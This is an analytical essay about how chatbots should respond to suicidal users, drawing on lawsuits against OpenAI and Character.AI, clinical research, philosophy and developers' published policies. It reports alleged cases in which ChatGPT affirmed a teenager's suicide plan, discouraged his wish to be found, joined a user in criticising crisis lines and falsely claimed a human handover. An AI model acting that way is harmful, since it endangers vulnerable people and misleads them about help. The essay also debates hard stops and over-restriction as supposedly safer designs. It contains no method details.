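| Stop marketing without proper safety disclosures | Marketing to minors | Marketing to all consumers |
| Delete models and data built from certain conversations | Those with Adam and other minors | Those with Lines and other vulnerable users |
| Verify age | All users | No |
| Require parental consent and provide parental controls | Minors | No |
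| Tell parents when a user expresses suicidal ideation | Minors | No |

Like the other demands concerning minors, age checks are meant to protect children, but OpenAI would have to check adults as well to identify the children.

Under the Raines' list, parents would be notified as soon as a child expressed suicidal ideation, but the conversation would end only when methods came up. Elsewhere in the same complaint, the Raines ask for termination over "self-harm content", which could cover far more. Under the narrower wording, Adam's December 2024 message about suicide and his anxiety might not have ended the conversation, but it might have triggered a notice to his parents about four months before he died. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, so OpenAI may not have needed a new age check to know that he was a minor.

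The other suits add to the list:

- In her own lawsuit, Garcia proposed limiting Character.AI to adults, clearer warnings, parental controls and removing the features that made its characters seem human. She later asked Congress to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to ban "romantic or sensual" output for children.
- Parents suing Character.AI in Texas wanted the app offline until the company had stronger guardrails, according to the legal news service MLex.
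- Kentucky has sued Character.AI over its alleged failure to set age gates, obtain parental consent or verify identity. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* reports that the state seeks damages and a court order changing the company's practices.
- The plaintiffs in *Shamblin* describe both termination and "robust crisis escalation" as safer designs that OpenAI could have used, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

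Garcia's case settled before any court could rule on her proposals. Some developers have since introduced versions of these measures themselves, including parental controls.

### Whether a stop would protect the person

A hard stop may leave someone alone when they are most at risk. Other users may also learn which thoughts to hide, and keep talking to the chatbot without giving it a reason to suggest help. If either happens often, the families have a weaker case that stopping needlessly is the less serious mistake, because cutting someone off could also contribute to a death.

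Some of the plaintiffs' evidence makes this objection plausible. Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts. If ChatGPT had ended the conversation, he might have turned to his family or told nobody. He might also have gone to another chatbot, since OpenAI says he had already used one to find information about suicide.

The suit over Alice, a 24-year-old Canadian woman, supports both sides. Legal Reader's *California Man Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Encouraged Him to Attempt Suicide* describes her mother's claim that ChatGPT gave Alice a crisis referral, continued the conversation after she rejected it, and joined her in criticizing crisis lines. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had programmed the model "to prioritize Alice's preferences and engagement over her safety and wellbeing". For her mother's lawyers, this shows why a referral that the user can reject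 isn't enough. But if ChatGPT had displayed a helpline number and closed the chat, Alice would have been left with the same help she had just turned down.

Supporters of a hard stop can reply that the chatbot should hand the user over to a person. A counsellor could join before the chatbot withdrew, so that the user was never alone. But a false handover could do serious harm, because someone who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere. In *Shamblin*, Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human, but connected him to nobody and continued the conversation.

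A live handover would need trained people at all hours, in many countries and languages. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users discussing suicide each week is about 7,000 an hour. Many of those users would not need a counsellor, but even a small fraction would require a large service. The specific orders requested by the Raines and Lines do not include a live handover.

The complaints provide more evidence about what happens when a chatbot continues a conversation than when it stops. If the allegations are true, continuing went badly for Adam, Alice and Lines, but that doesn't establish that a hard stop would have gone better. The Raines' complaint cites no study of what users do after a chatbot cuts them off. The fear that users would learn to hide their thoughts is also a prediction. Researchers could get better evidence by following users after a stop to see whether they contacted anyone,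 returned with more guarded messages or moved to another service.

Telling a parent avoids part of the objection, because a parent can stay with the child after the conversation ends. Adam's case is the best support for this approach. On 27 March he allegedly wanted someone to find out and stop him, and a notice to his parents would have served that wish. Notifying parents would help other children less, particularly those in danger at home. For an adult, there may be no obvious person to notify, and Lines's proposed orders would end the conversation without requiring OpenAI to tell anyone.

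## The defence: point to help and leave users their freedom and privacy

OpenAI holds that adults should be free to talk to ChatGPT about almost anything, including suicide, and that the chatbot should respond to signs of suicidal intent by pointing the person to help. The company set out this position on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and refer the user to crisis support. The conversation can then continue, and the user decides whether to take the advice. The families allege that ChatGPT often behaved very differently, and no court has yet decided whether it did.

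### OpenAI's principles for adults and teenagers

Sam Altman gave the fullest statement of the company's reasoning on 16 September 2025, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He compared talking to an AI system with talking to a doctor or lawyer, and argued that the law should protect both kinds of conversation equally. He also wanted to let people use ChatGPT as they liked "within very broad bounds of safety", and wrote that the company's internal phrase for this is "Treat our adult users like adults". For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom.

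The two posts together gave these rules, some of which OpenAI was still building:

| Situation | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for suicide instructions | ChatGPT refuses | ChatGPT refuses |
| User wants help with a story that depicts a suicide | ChatGPT helps | ChatGPT declines |
| User expresses suicidal ideation | ChatGPT refers the user to help, and OpenAI does not tell the police | OpenAI tries to contact the parents or, if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities |
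| OpenAI is unsure of the user's age | ChatGPT applies the under-18 rules | ChatGPT applies the under-18 rules |

A month later Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious issues and could relax most of the restrictions. The quoted post gives no figures to support that. Fortune (2025) reported that he responded to critics of the plan to allow erotica by saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

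In the same reply, Altman made a large exception to his principle. OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very different from users who are not", according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post*. An adult therefore gets full freedom only while OpenAI's systems detect no crisis. If those systems often miss crises, OpenAI will give that freedom to some of the people it meant to exclude.

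OpenAI kept the principle in 2026. In March it postponed the erotica feature, but a spokesperson said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). When Elon Musk, who owns a rival chatbot, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, Altman answered that OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while letting everyone else benefit. Landymore objects in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis* that Altman almost treated the deaths as an inevitable result of the product's popularity.

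### The people a stricter rule would affect

Most people who bring up suicide are probably not about to act. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues similarly that the vast majority of people who use chatbots for mental health support are not in acute crisis. They may be lonely, anxious or getting over a break-up. The article gives no count, and people who mention suicide are a smaller group at higher average risk. Still, many of them will have passing thoughts and no plan, and a safeguard that reacts to the subject alone would interrupt them too.

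Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that pushing a helpline at the first mention of distress, or abruptly ending the conversation, can make some people feel ashamed or more hopeless. The families, by contrast, think a needless interruption does little harm. Some users already know about the helpline and came to the chatbot for something else. Miers and Yeh expect companies that fear lawsuits to use both responses anyway, because either looks safe in court. Their article doesn't compare users who were cut off with users who weren't, so the size of this harm is as uncertain as the benefit the families expect from a hard stop.

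Other people have reasons to discuss suicide that are unrelated to their own safety. A historian may be studying how newspapers once reported it, and a widow may want to understand why her husband gave no sign. Giving them a helpline number would not answer their questions. Altman gave the example of a fiction writer. A story can show how a death affects a family without explaining how the person died, so ChatGPT could help with the story and still refuse to give dangerous details.

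The harder case is a user who asks for fiction after talking about their own suicidal thoughts, as Adam Raine allegedly did. Altman's September post doesn't address it. His later exception for people in crisis suggests that the chatbot should give more weight to the earlier messages than to the request for a story. Someone who values freedom can accept that, since the user wrote both.

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that if suits over adults' delusions and distress succeed, developers will have to remove anything that might trigger their most vulnerable users, and capable adults will get the same restricted product. Those restrictions would go well beyond the orders that Lines and the Raines request, which concern self-harm, warnings and oversight. But a company trying to avoid the next lawsuit may restrict more than a court has ordered. Whether the constitution protects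 a chatbot's replies as speech is a separate legal question.

### What people will confide

The privacy argument is that people won't tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expect it to report them. Miers and Yeh say that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and that some stay away for fear of an intervention they haven't agreed to. Others fear for their careers. Pilots, for example, can lose their certification for getting treatment.

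Some older evidence suggests that people are more open when they are anonymous. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that many students hide suicidal thoughts and that people disclose more in anonymous assessments. One of the cited studies, on a computer interview for predicting suicide risk, dates from 1973. But a ChatGPT account is not anonymous in the same way, because it can hold a name, payment details and months of conversations.

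In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, but that it might refer threats against other people. Techdirt (2025) complained that demands for liability had led the company to announce plans to "spy on user conversations and report them to law enforcement". This misdescribed the policy on suicide at the time. Two weeks later, though, Altman announced that OpenAI would contact the authorities about some teenagers, so Techdirt had some reason to worry about where demands for liability would lead.

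Altman's comparison with doctors helps OpenAI less than it seems to. A doctor keeps confidences as part of a wider duty to look after the patient, and in many places may break them to prevent a death. If conversations with ChatGPT deserve the same protection, users could reasonably expect OpenAI to accept some of the same duties. The privacy OpenAI offers is also incomplete. Altman wrote that automated systems would monitor for serious misuse and that OpenAI might pass conversations involving a threat to someone's life to human reviewers.

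NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that Sophie did eventually tell her parents she was suicidal, about two months before she died by suicide. Her case supports the claim that people tell a chatbot things they keep from everyone else, at least for a time. But that privacy also meant that the people close to her could not respond to what she had told only ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had warned her that it might tell someone, she might have accepted that or told it nothing.

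OpenAI has since tried to reconcile privacy and safety by asking for consent in advance. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can name another adult whom the company may alert. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the alert. If they send it, the contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the chat.

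This respects a choice the user made when calmer, and people with experience of suicidal thoughts have asked for something similar. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), members of peer support groups run by psychologist Ursula Whiteside's organisation told her in focus groups that they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But ChatGPT did not prompt the reporter, an existing user, or a colleague who set up a new account to choose one. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" without giving numbers. A private chatbot may matter most to people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, but another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that they would sign up.

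### Users who say a chatbot helped them

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Defenders most often cite a figure from Maples and colleagues, who in late 2021 surveyed 1,006 students aged 18 or over who had used Replika, a companion chatbot, for more than a month. The researchers recruited them by email from a list of the app's users and paid each a $20 gift card for the 40-to-60-minute survey. Thirty participants, or 3 per cent, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

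These answers were unprompted, so the survey may have missed others who would have said the same. But it could not include anyone who had died, and it left out people who had quit the app within a month. Its participants were volunteers describing their own past, and it had no comparison group of similar students who had never used Replika. Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and call for more research before anyone draws conclusions about whether such chatbots work.

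404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* criticises the study for glossing over years of reports that Replika had also thrown users into mental health crises. The survey did record some complaints, including one from a participant who felt dependent on the app, and more than a third of participants reported no benefit. Of the thirty, 37 per cent said Replika had stimulated their human relationships, which counts against the fear that chatbots replace people. Another 13 per cent said it had displaced those relationships, and the rest didn't say.

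The Replika of 2021 was also different from the ChatGPT in the lawsuits. It combined a language model with a library of phrases developed from scripts by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users to human help when they used certain words about depression, suicide or abuse. The thirty students had used a product with referrals built in, so their answers give some support to combining a referral with further conversation, but they provide little evidence about an open-ended model that might praise a suicide plan.

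Techdirt admits that the data are old and self-reported but stresses that the researchers were independent academics and that *Nature* published the study. The study appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a more specialised journal. A later correction (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024, *Author Correction*) names a Stanford institute as the funder.

Miers and Yeh also cite a survey of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13 per cent had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92 per cent of those had found it helpful. That result covers far more than suicide, and it doesn't show that the advice was good, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may call a sycophantic chatbot helpful. Together, the two surveys make it likely that a hard stop would deprive some people of something they value, but they don't show how many deaths chatbots have prevented or caused.

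### Why the argument changes for teenagers

The right to run one's own life belongs mainly to adults, but much of the public anger at OpenAI concerns children. Pederson (2025), a humanities professor, argues that what Altman calls freedom is just deregulation and isn't worth risking children's lives for. OpenAI now largely accepts that teenagers need different treatment. In August 2026 it introduced a stricter version of ChatGPT for every user it identifies as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

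That concession protects the argument as it applies to adults but does little to defend OpenAI's past treatment of minors. The company wrote in August 2025 that it had "historically" set one ideal behaviour for all users and had only later added protections for those it knew to be under 18. If Adam Raine received much the same replies as an adult would have, OpenAI can't justify them by appealing to adults' freedom.

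Separate rules also reduce privacy, because OpenAI has to distinguish adults from children. Altman said the company might ask for identification in some cases and called this a compromise worth making. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* opposes a federal bill partly because the bill would make adults give up their anonymity to prove their age. OpenAI can instead estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, but Tom's Guide reported that some adults had complained of being classed as teenagers.

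Teenagers also have an interest in privacy. The same Senate bill would require companies to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* attacks this as a single, highly invasive model of supervision. OpenAI's approach is narrower because parents with linked accounts get limited alerts and can't read the chats. However, OpenAI's rule against discussing suicide with minors could be too strict. Read literally, it would prevent a 15-year-old from talking to the chatbot about a friend who had died by suicide, even if the teenager was in no danger.

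Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version of ChatGPT amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows how to make the chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for everyone. Altman could answer that adults may reasonably refuse protections that suit a child. That is a good reason not to extend a ban on dark fiction to adults. It is a weaker reason not to extend the rule that stops the teenage version from suggesting it has feelings for the user, since an adult who never asked for such declarations loses no freedom without them.

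### When other replies undo the referral

A referral also does little good if the chatbot's next reply helps with a suicide plan. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, but the same conversations allegedly included practical assistance with his plan. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

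Defenders can say that a chatbot answer giving suicide instructions breaks the policy they support. OpenAI's stated rules never allowed ChatGPT to give such instructions, so if it did, the remedy is to make its refusals more reliable and leave other conversations alone. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI also asked people to reserve judgment because, it said, initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

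If that reply is right, there is still a case for letting adults talk about suicide, but a referral can no longer be the main safeguard. The user's protection then depends mostly on the rest of the conversation, including whether the chatbot refuses practical help with suicide and encourages the person to confide in someone. Miers and Yeh give another reason to doubt referrals, since they think a blunt one can leave some people worse off. If they are right, repeating a helpline number 100 times may annoy a person who has already decided not to call.

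## The clinical view: keep talking, but refuse to help with the plan

Suicide-prevention practice suggests a third position, which treats the conversation and the plan separately. The chatbot defers to the user on what to talk about, at what pace and for how long, but it won't help with the plan, praise it or agree that it makes sense. If Adam Raine's parents are right, ChatGPT did nearly the opposite by discouraging his wish to be found and affirming his plan.

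### How clinicians respond to someone at risk

Clinicians begin by asking the person directly about suicide. Many people won't mention it themselves, partly because of the stigma, as *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* points out. Researchers have repeatedly tested the traditional worry that asking might put the idea into someone's head.

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies of people who answered questions about suicide or saw material about it. Suicidal ideation fell slightly (by 0.13 on a standardised scale, where 0.2 counts as small), and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29 per cent lower. Ideation fell nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults. Part of this fall was measured by comparing the same people before and after, so it might have happened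 anyway.

Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues instead pooled eight studies that compared people who had answered such questions with people who had not. They found no statistically significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but want more good trials before drawing a firm conclusion. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a review of thirteen articles, also found no significant harm. Nor did repeated questioning significantly harm 192 children with an average age of ten, according to the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*.

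There is fairly good evidence that asking people about suicide does no harm, and weaker evidence that it helps. But these studies did not test questions from a chatbot playing a character, and asking is little protection if the next reply encourages suicide, as Megan Garcia alleges happened to her son.

After asking, the clinician listens. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* recommends gradually and sympathetically exploring how often the thoughts come, how intrusive they are and whether the person sees suicide as the only way out. A yes-or-no questionnaire would miss much of this, including any ambivalence. A language model can do some of this exploration. ChatGPT's alleged reply to Adam on 10 March, which supported the part of him that hesitated, was close to what a clinician might have said.

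The clinician also tries to judge how near the danger is by asking about intent, timing and what the person has within reach. This judgment is often wrong. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a British inquiry which found that mental health services had classed most people who died by suicide as low risk at their final contact. Direct questions also miss many people. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* describes a review of 70 studies, which found that 60 per cent of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when asked earlier. Outside psychiatric settings the figure was 80 per cent. Some of them may have hidden their thoughts, and others may not have had any yet. In either case, a chatbot shouldn't permanently rule out risk after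 one reassuring answer.

Clinicians can take the remaining steps without a confident prediction. They help the person write a safety plan, which is a short list of signs that a bad period is starting, things that have helped before, and people and services to contact. They also try to make anything the person might use for self-harm harder to reach, so that acting on an impulse takes longer. Finally, they bring in other people, preferably with the person's agreement.

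### How often a crisis passes

These steps assume that the most dangerous hours will pass. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* describes several theories of why they might. One treats suicidal ideation as a changing balance between a wish to die and a wish to live. Another describes a distinct state of frantic hopelessness and rigid thinking that may begin only hours or minutes before someone acts. Repeated surveys of the same people support the idea of rapid change. According to *Advances in Research on Adolescent Suicide and a High Priority Agenda*, suicidal ideation seems to vary at least as much within one person over a day as between people, perhaps especially in adolescents.

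*Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* pooled results from follow-up studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. An estimated 1.6 per cent died by suicide within a year and 4.2 per cent within ten years, so about 96 in 100 did not die by suicide in those ten years.

In *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, a study of young people after their first hospital-treated episode of self-harm, 0.26 per cent died by suicide within a year, but about 8 per cent attempted suicide and 17 per cent harmed themselves again. The risk was highest in the first month.

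The two studies suggest that most people who reach hospital after harming themselves will not later die by suicide, which is a strong reason not to treat a person's judgment during a suicidal crisis as final. The studies can't show how often such a crisis passes without help, because hospitals had treated the people in them and some people who harm themselves don't intend to die.

The pooled results are also a reason not to limit protection to the young. The one-year death rate was 2.4 per cent in the groups with a higher average age and 1.1 per cent in the younger groups.

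### One message and three replies

In a hypothetical case, a 41-year-old man writes to a general-purpose chatbot late one evening, a month after his divorce. He says he has decided to end his life this week and doesn't want a crisis line number. He asks the chatbot to check his plan for anything he has missed. He also mentions that he didn't pick up when his brother called on Sunday.

| Reply | What the chatbot does | How far it defers |
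|---|---|---|
| Compliant | It tells him that the decision is his and checks the plan | On both the conversation and the plan |
| Hard stop | It writes, "I can't continue this conversation. Please call or text 988," and closes the chat | On neither |
| Clinical | It writes, "I won't help with the plan, but I'd like to keep talking. Are you thinking of acting on this tonight?" | On the conversation only |

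The compliant reply treats one message as everything he wants. But he chose to mention his brother, which had nothing to do with his request, and he may be hoping someone will ask about it. The hard stop rightly refuses to help with the plan but offers only the phone number he had already said he didn't want.

In the clinical reply, the chatbot also refuses to help him with the plan but lets him keep talking. If he says he isn't sure about tonight, it can ask what is making him hesitate. It can suggest that he move anything he might use out of reach, without asking him to name it. It can then return to the missed call and offer to help him write a text asking his brother to come over.

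If he answers that he means to act tonight, the chatbot should override some of his wishes about the conversation too. It should give him the number anyway, urge him to contact emergency services or his brother at once, and keep talking with him while he does.

The argument for this reply rests more on clinical experience than on trials. McCabe and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was considerable evidence on what to assess when exploring suicidal thoughts, but little on how to respond to reduce them. Researchers could safely start testing the three approaches by showing invented exchanges to people who have been suicidal and asking which reply would have made them more likely to contact someone. That would measure their opinions rather than what they would do in a crisis, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.

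### When a choice is voluntary enough

Sam Altman's principle of treating adults like adults resembles an argument in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he also wrote that a passer-by may hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to get across and doesn't want to fall. If the danger is only possible, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect.

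Mill's traveller is missing a fact and would turn back if he knew it, but a suicidal person may know exactly what their plan would do. The argument for intervening therefore depends mostly on Mill's exceptions for people who cannot reflect properly.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, developed those exceptions in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended soft paternalism, the view that one may interfere with a person's self-regarding choice only when it is not voluntary enough to be truly theirs. Ignorance, pressure, mental illness and temporary states such as panic or exhaustion can make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg thought that a choice should have to be more voluntary when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse, and that one may intervene briefly to find out whether it is voluntary.

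A chatbot that declines to help with a plan interferes much less than the passer-by who holds someone back, because it leaves the user as free as before. A person could reject soft paternalism altogether and still think that a company may refuse to help. Whether the user's choice is voluntary matters more in deciding how hard the chatbot should press them to accept help, and whether the company should alert someone without their consent.

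Mill's exception for children would cover a 14-year-old such as Sewell Setzer, however calmly the child described their wishes. A chatbot can still let a child that age choose what to discuss, since being listened to may make them more willing to talk. But it shouldn't treat a request for secrecy as decisive, and a developer that knows a child is at risk would need a good reason, such as danger at home, not to tell a parent.

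An adult who usually makes good decisions may lose the ability to reflect for a few hours during an acute crisis. Feinberg's idea of a brief intervention fits this case well, because a short delay may save the life of someone whose view could still change, while taking little from anyone whose view is settled.

The test is less helpful for an adult who calmly describes a wish to die that has lasted for years. Such a wish may not be voluntary, because depression can last for years and still respond to treatment. Adam Raine wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and few people would call that a settled choice. But some adults might meet even Feinberg's standard, and a soft paternalist would then have no grounds for restraining them.

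A chatbot can't reliably identify those adults from what they write. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users, since the reply is in effect a policy for all of them. Some of the 1,000 would be describing a treatable illness as a settled decision, and a chatbot that helped with the plan would be helping them too. It should therefore refuse everyone, but it needn't tell this particular adult that he is incapable of deciding, because it can honestly say that it has no way of knowing.

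Terminally ill people in places where assisted dying is lawful are in a different position, because the law requires someone to check that their choice is voluntary. In Oregon, for example, two doctors must confirm that the patient is terminally ill, capable of deciding and acting voluntarily, and the state's law does not classify a death under it as suicide. If a patient asks a chatbot who qualifies, giving only a helpline number would not answer the question. The chatbot can explain the law, help the patient prepare questions about palliative care and talk about what they fear, while leaving every practical step to the doctors. If the same patient wrote about acting alone, the right response would again be to keep talking but refuse to help with the plan.

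### Szasz and the critics of coercive care

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz rejected the assumption that suicidal people are usually too ill to choose. In *Fatal Freedom* (1999), he argued that people are responsible for the act of suicide and that psychiatrists have no right to prevent it by force. A follower of Szasz would also distrust a test of whether the choice is voluntary, because nobody could pass it if a psychiatrist could cite the wish to die as proof of incompetence.

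That is a fair warning about how people might misuse the test. They can avoid this misuse by looking for evidence of impaired judgment in something other than the wish itself. For example, if ChatGPT had acted on Michael Lines's alleged worry that he was delusional, it would have been relying on his own doubt about his state of mind.

Szasz objected to force rather than to help that people accept, so his argument has little bearing on a chatbot that keeps talking but refuses to help with a suicide plan. It applies much more directly to calling the police or a relative against an adult's wishes.

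Other critics accept that a crisis can impair judgment but argue that coercive care can make matters worse. A person the police have taken to hospital may decide never to mention suicidal thoughts again. These critics can also point to *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, which reports that the rate of suicide attempts is higher in the first three months after psychiatric discharge than in the next five years combined.

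That figure means that getting someone into hospital isn't enough to make them safe. It doesn't show that hospital care causes attempts, since hospitals admit people who are already at high risk. Fear of losing control over what happens next could also keep people from asking for help. Clinicians can reduce that fear by choosing the least coercive step that would work and explaining in advance when they might involve someone else.

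Chatbots can at least avoid making false promises about this. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the instructions Claude receives before conversations in the company's consumer app, including one not to make categorical claims about whether a helpline will keep a call confidential or involve the authorities, because the answer varies.

### What Anthropic and other developers have adopted

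Anthropic's published guidance is close to the clinical view. The Opus 5 instructions put a distressed user's wellbeing ahead of the task, "because a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". If a user mentions distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold it and talk about the distress instead. If a user shows signs of mania or psychosis, Claude should accept the feelings without confirming the false beliefs. Lines's lawyers allege that ChatGPT failed to do this.

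In an undated protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic explains that it wants Claude to remain supportive and encourage contact with other people because crisis-intervention practice aims to reduce isolation and ensure people feel heard. It also states that Claude is not a therapist. A classifier, a small program that scans the conversation, can trigger a banner with local helplines, including when the user is writing fiction centred on suicide. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal.

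A clinician can ask a suicidal person what they are thinking of using and arrange for someone to take it away. The Opus 5 instructions forbid Claude to name or list methods, even to help keep the person safe, because mentioning them could trigger the person. Claude can still suggest moving anything dangerous out of reach, but only in general terms.

Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should respect an adult's decision to take up a legal but very dangerous activity, though it may express concern. Mill's bridge helps explain why suicide is different. A mountaineer who knows the risks wants to come home, and Mill would have others warn her and then let her go. Askell and Carlsmith also worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when it wouldn't serve the person, could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the user. But they want Claude to refer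 people to emergency services whenever life is at risk, even if the business using the model instructs otherwise.

Anthropic's rule on ending conversations is the clearest contrast with the hard stop that the families want. In August 2025, the company gave two models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users, mainly as a precaution in case the models have some form of welfare. It told the models not to do this when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, according to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025).

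It has since become harder to check whether that exception still applies. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published instructions for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, no longer mentioned the ability to end conversations. When he asked the model, it replied that the rules were in an unpublished part of its instructions. Its summary did not include the exception for people at risk, but such summaries may be incomplete.

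Under the Opus 5 instructions, Claude also should not ask users to stay when they are ready to leave. In ordinary conversations, this guards against the engagement tactics that the families allege. A clinician, however, would want to know that a suicidal person was safe before they left. The instruction to put wellbeing first might allow Claude to make an exception, but the published text is unclear on this point.

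Written guidance describes only what a company wants its model to do. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts set up as teenagers, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers described self-harm, and maintained that response when they pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media concluded that Claude could not reliably balance giving information, listening and referring people elsewhere, as the clinical view requires, and recommended that teenagers not use it for emotional support.

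OpenAI's stated policy is partly similar, but the industry still has no common standard. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that works with AI companies, has called for shared guidance because products detect and respond to these risks in different and often opaque ways.

### What a chatbot cannot do afterwards

A clinician can phone the next day, book another appointment or, in an emergency, send someone to the person's home. A chatbot usually gets no further information unless the user comes back. Even then, the man in the invented exchange could write that he had texted his brother, and the chatbot couldn't check whether he had. Anthropic offers users a free safety plan through its crisis support page, but a plan doesn't show whether someone is still following it.

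This is a serious weakness, because the danger often continues after the first conversation. The study of young people found the highest risk in the month after an episode, when a clinician would want to stay in touch. OpenAI's trusted-contact scheme helps only if an adult has already named a contact. A developer could have its chatbot send follow-up messages, but a chatbot that kept writing to a lonely user might deepen the attachment that the families blame for some of the harm.

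The clinical view therefore works best when the chatbot can hand the person over to someone else, but many users may have no one else. According to Partnership on AI, millions of people rely on these tools as their main or only source of mental health support, and many of them are undiagnosed or have never been in treatment.

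## Did written rules or training make the chatbots defer?

OpenAI's written rules reflected much of the clinical view before Adam Raine started using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) barred the company's models from encouraging or enabling self-harm and told them not to quit conversations about mental health. If the Raines' allegations are true, ChatGPT stayed in the conversation as instructed but also helped with Adam's suicide plan, which the rules prohibited. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

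OpenAI's rules covered self-harm by name, so a missing rule probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT deferred to users. The Raines argue that OpenAI rewrote its rules to keep suicidal users talking. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's approval, which taught it to agree with users whatever the rules required. The remedy depends on the cause, because OpenAI can quickly rewrite a bad rule, but a trained habit could persist through many rewrites.

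### What OpenAI's rules required

The May 2024 Model Spec separated rules from defaults, and users could override only the defaults. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule. In conversations about mental health, the model's default was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also compared the model to an employee and the ChatGPT user to the employee's manager. The employee could suggest a better course but had to respect the manager's final decisions.

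When OpenAI (2025) revised the document in February 2025, it kept the ban and gave it the highest level of authority. The revision added that the model should tell users they are not alone and always urge them to get immediate help if danger is imminent. In OpenAI's sample exchange, a user asks about suicide methods, and the model refuses, gives a helpline number and offers to keep listening. OpenAI also made the instruction to stay in the conversation firmer ("never change or quit the conversation"), but gave it less authority than the ban.

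| Version | Self-harm | Good intentions | Staying in the conversation | User autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The model must not encourage or enable it | The model assumes the best and doesn't judge | Default: do not change or quit the conversation | The model respects the user's final decisions |
| February 2025 | Same ban, plus a duty to point to people who can help | The model assumes the best about ambiguous requests, within safety limits | Default: never change or quit the conversation | OpenAI aims to maximise it where safe and feasible |
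| October and December 2025 | Guidance extends to delusions and mania, with stricter principles for teenagers | No announced change | No announced change, but the model should not isolate users | Same aim |
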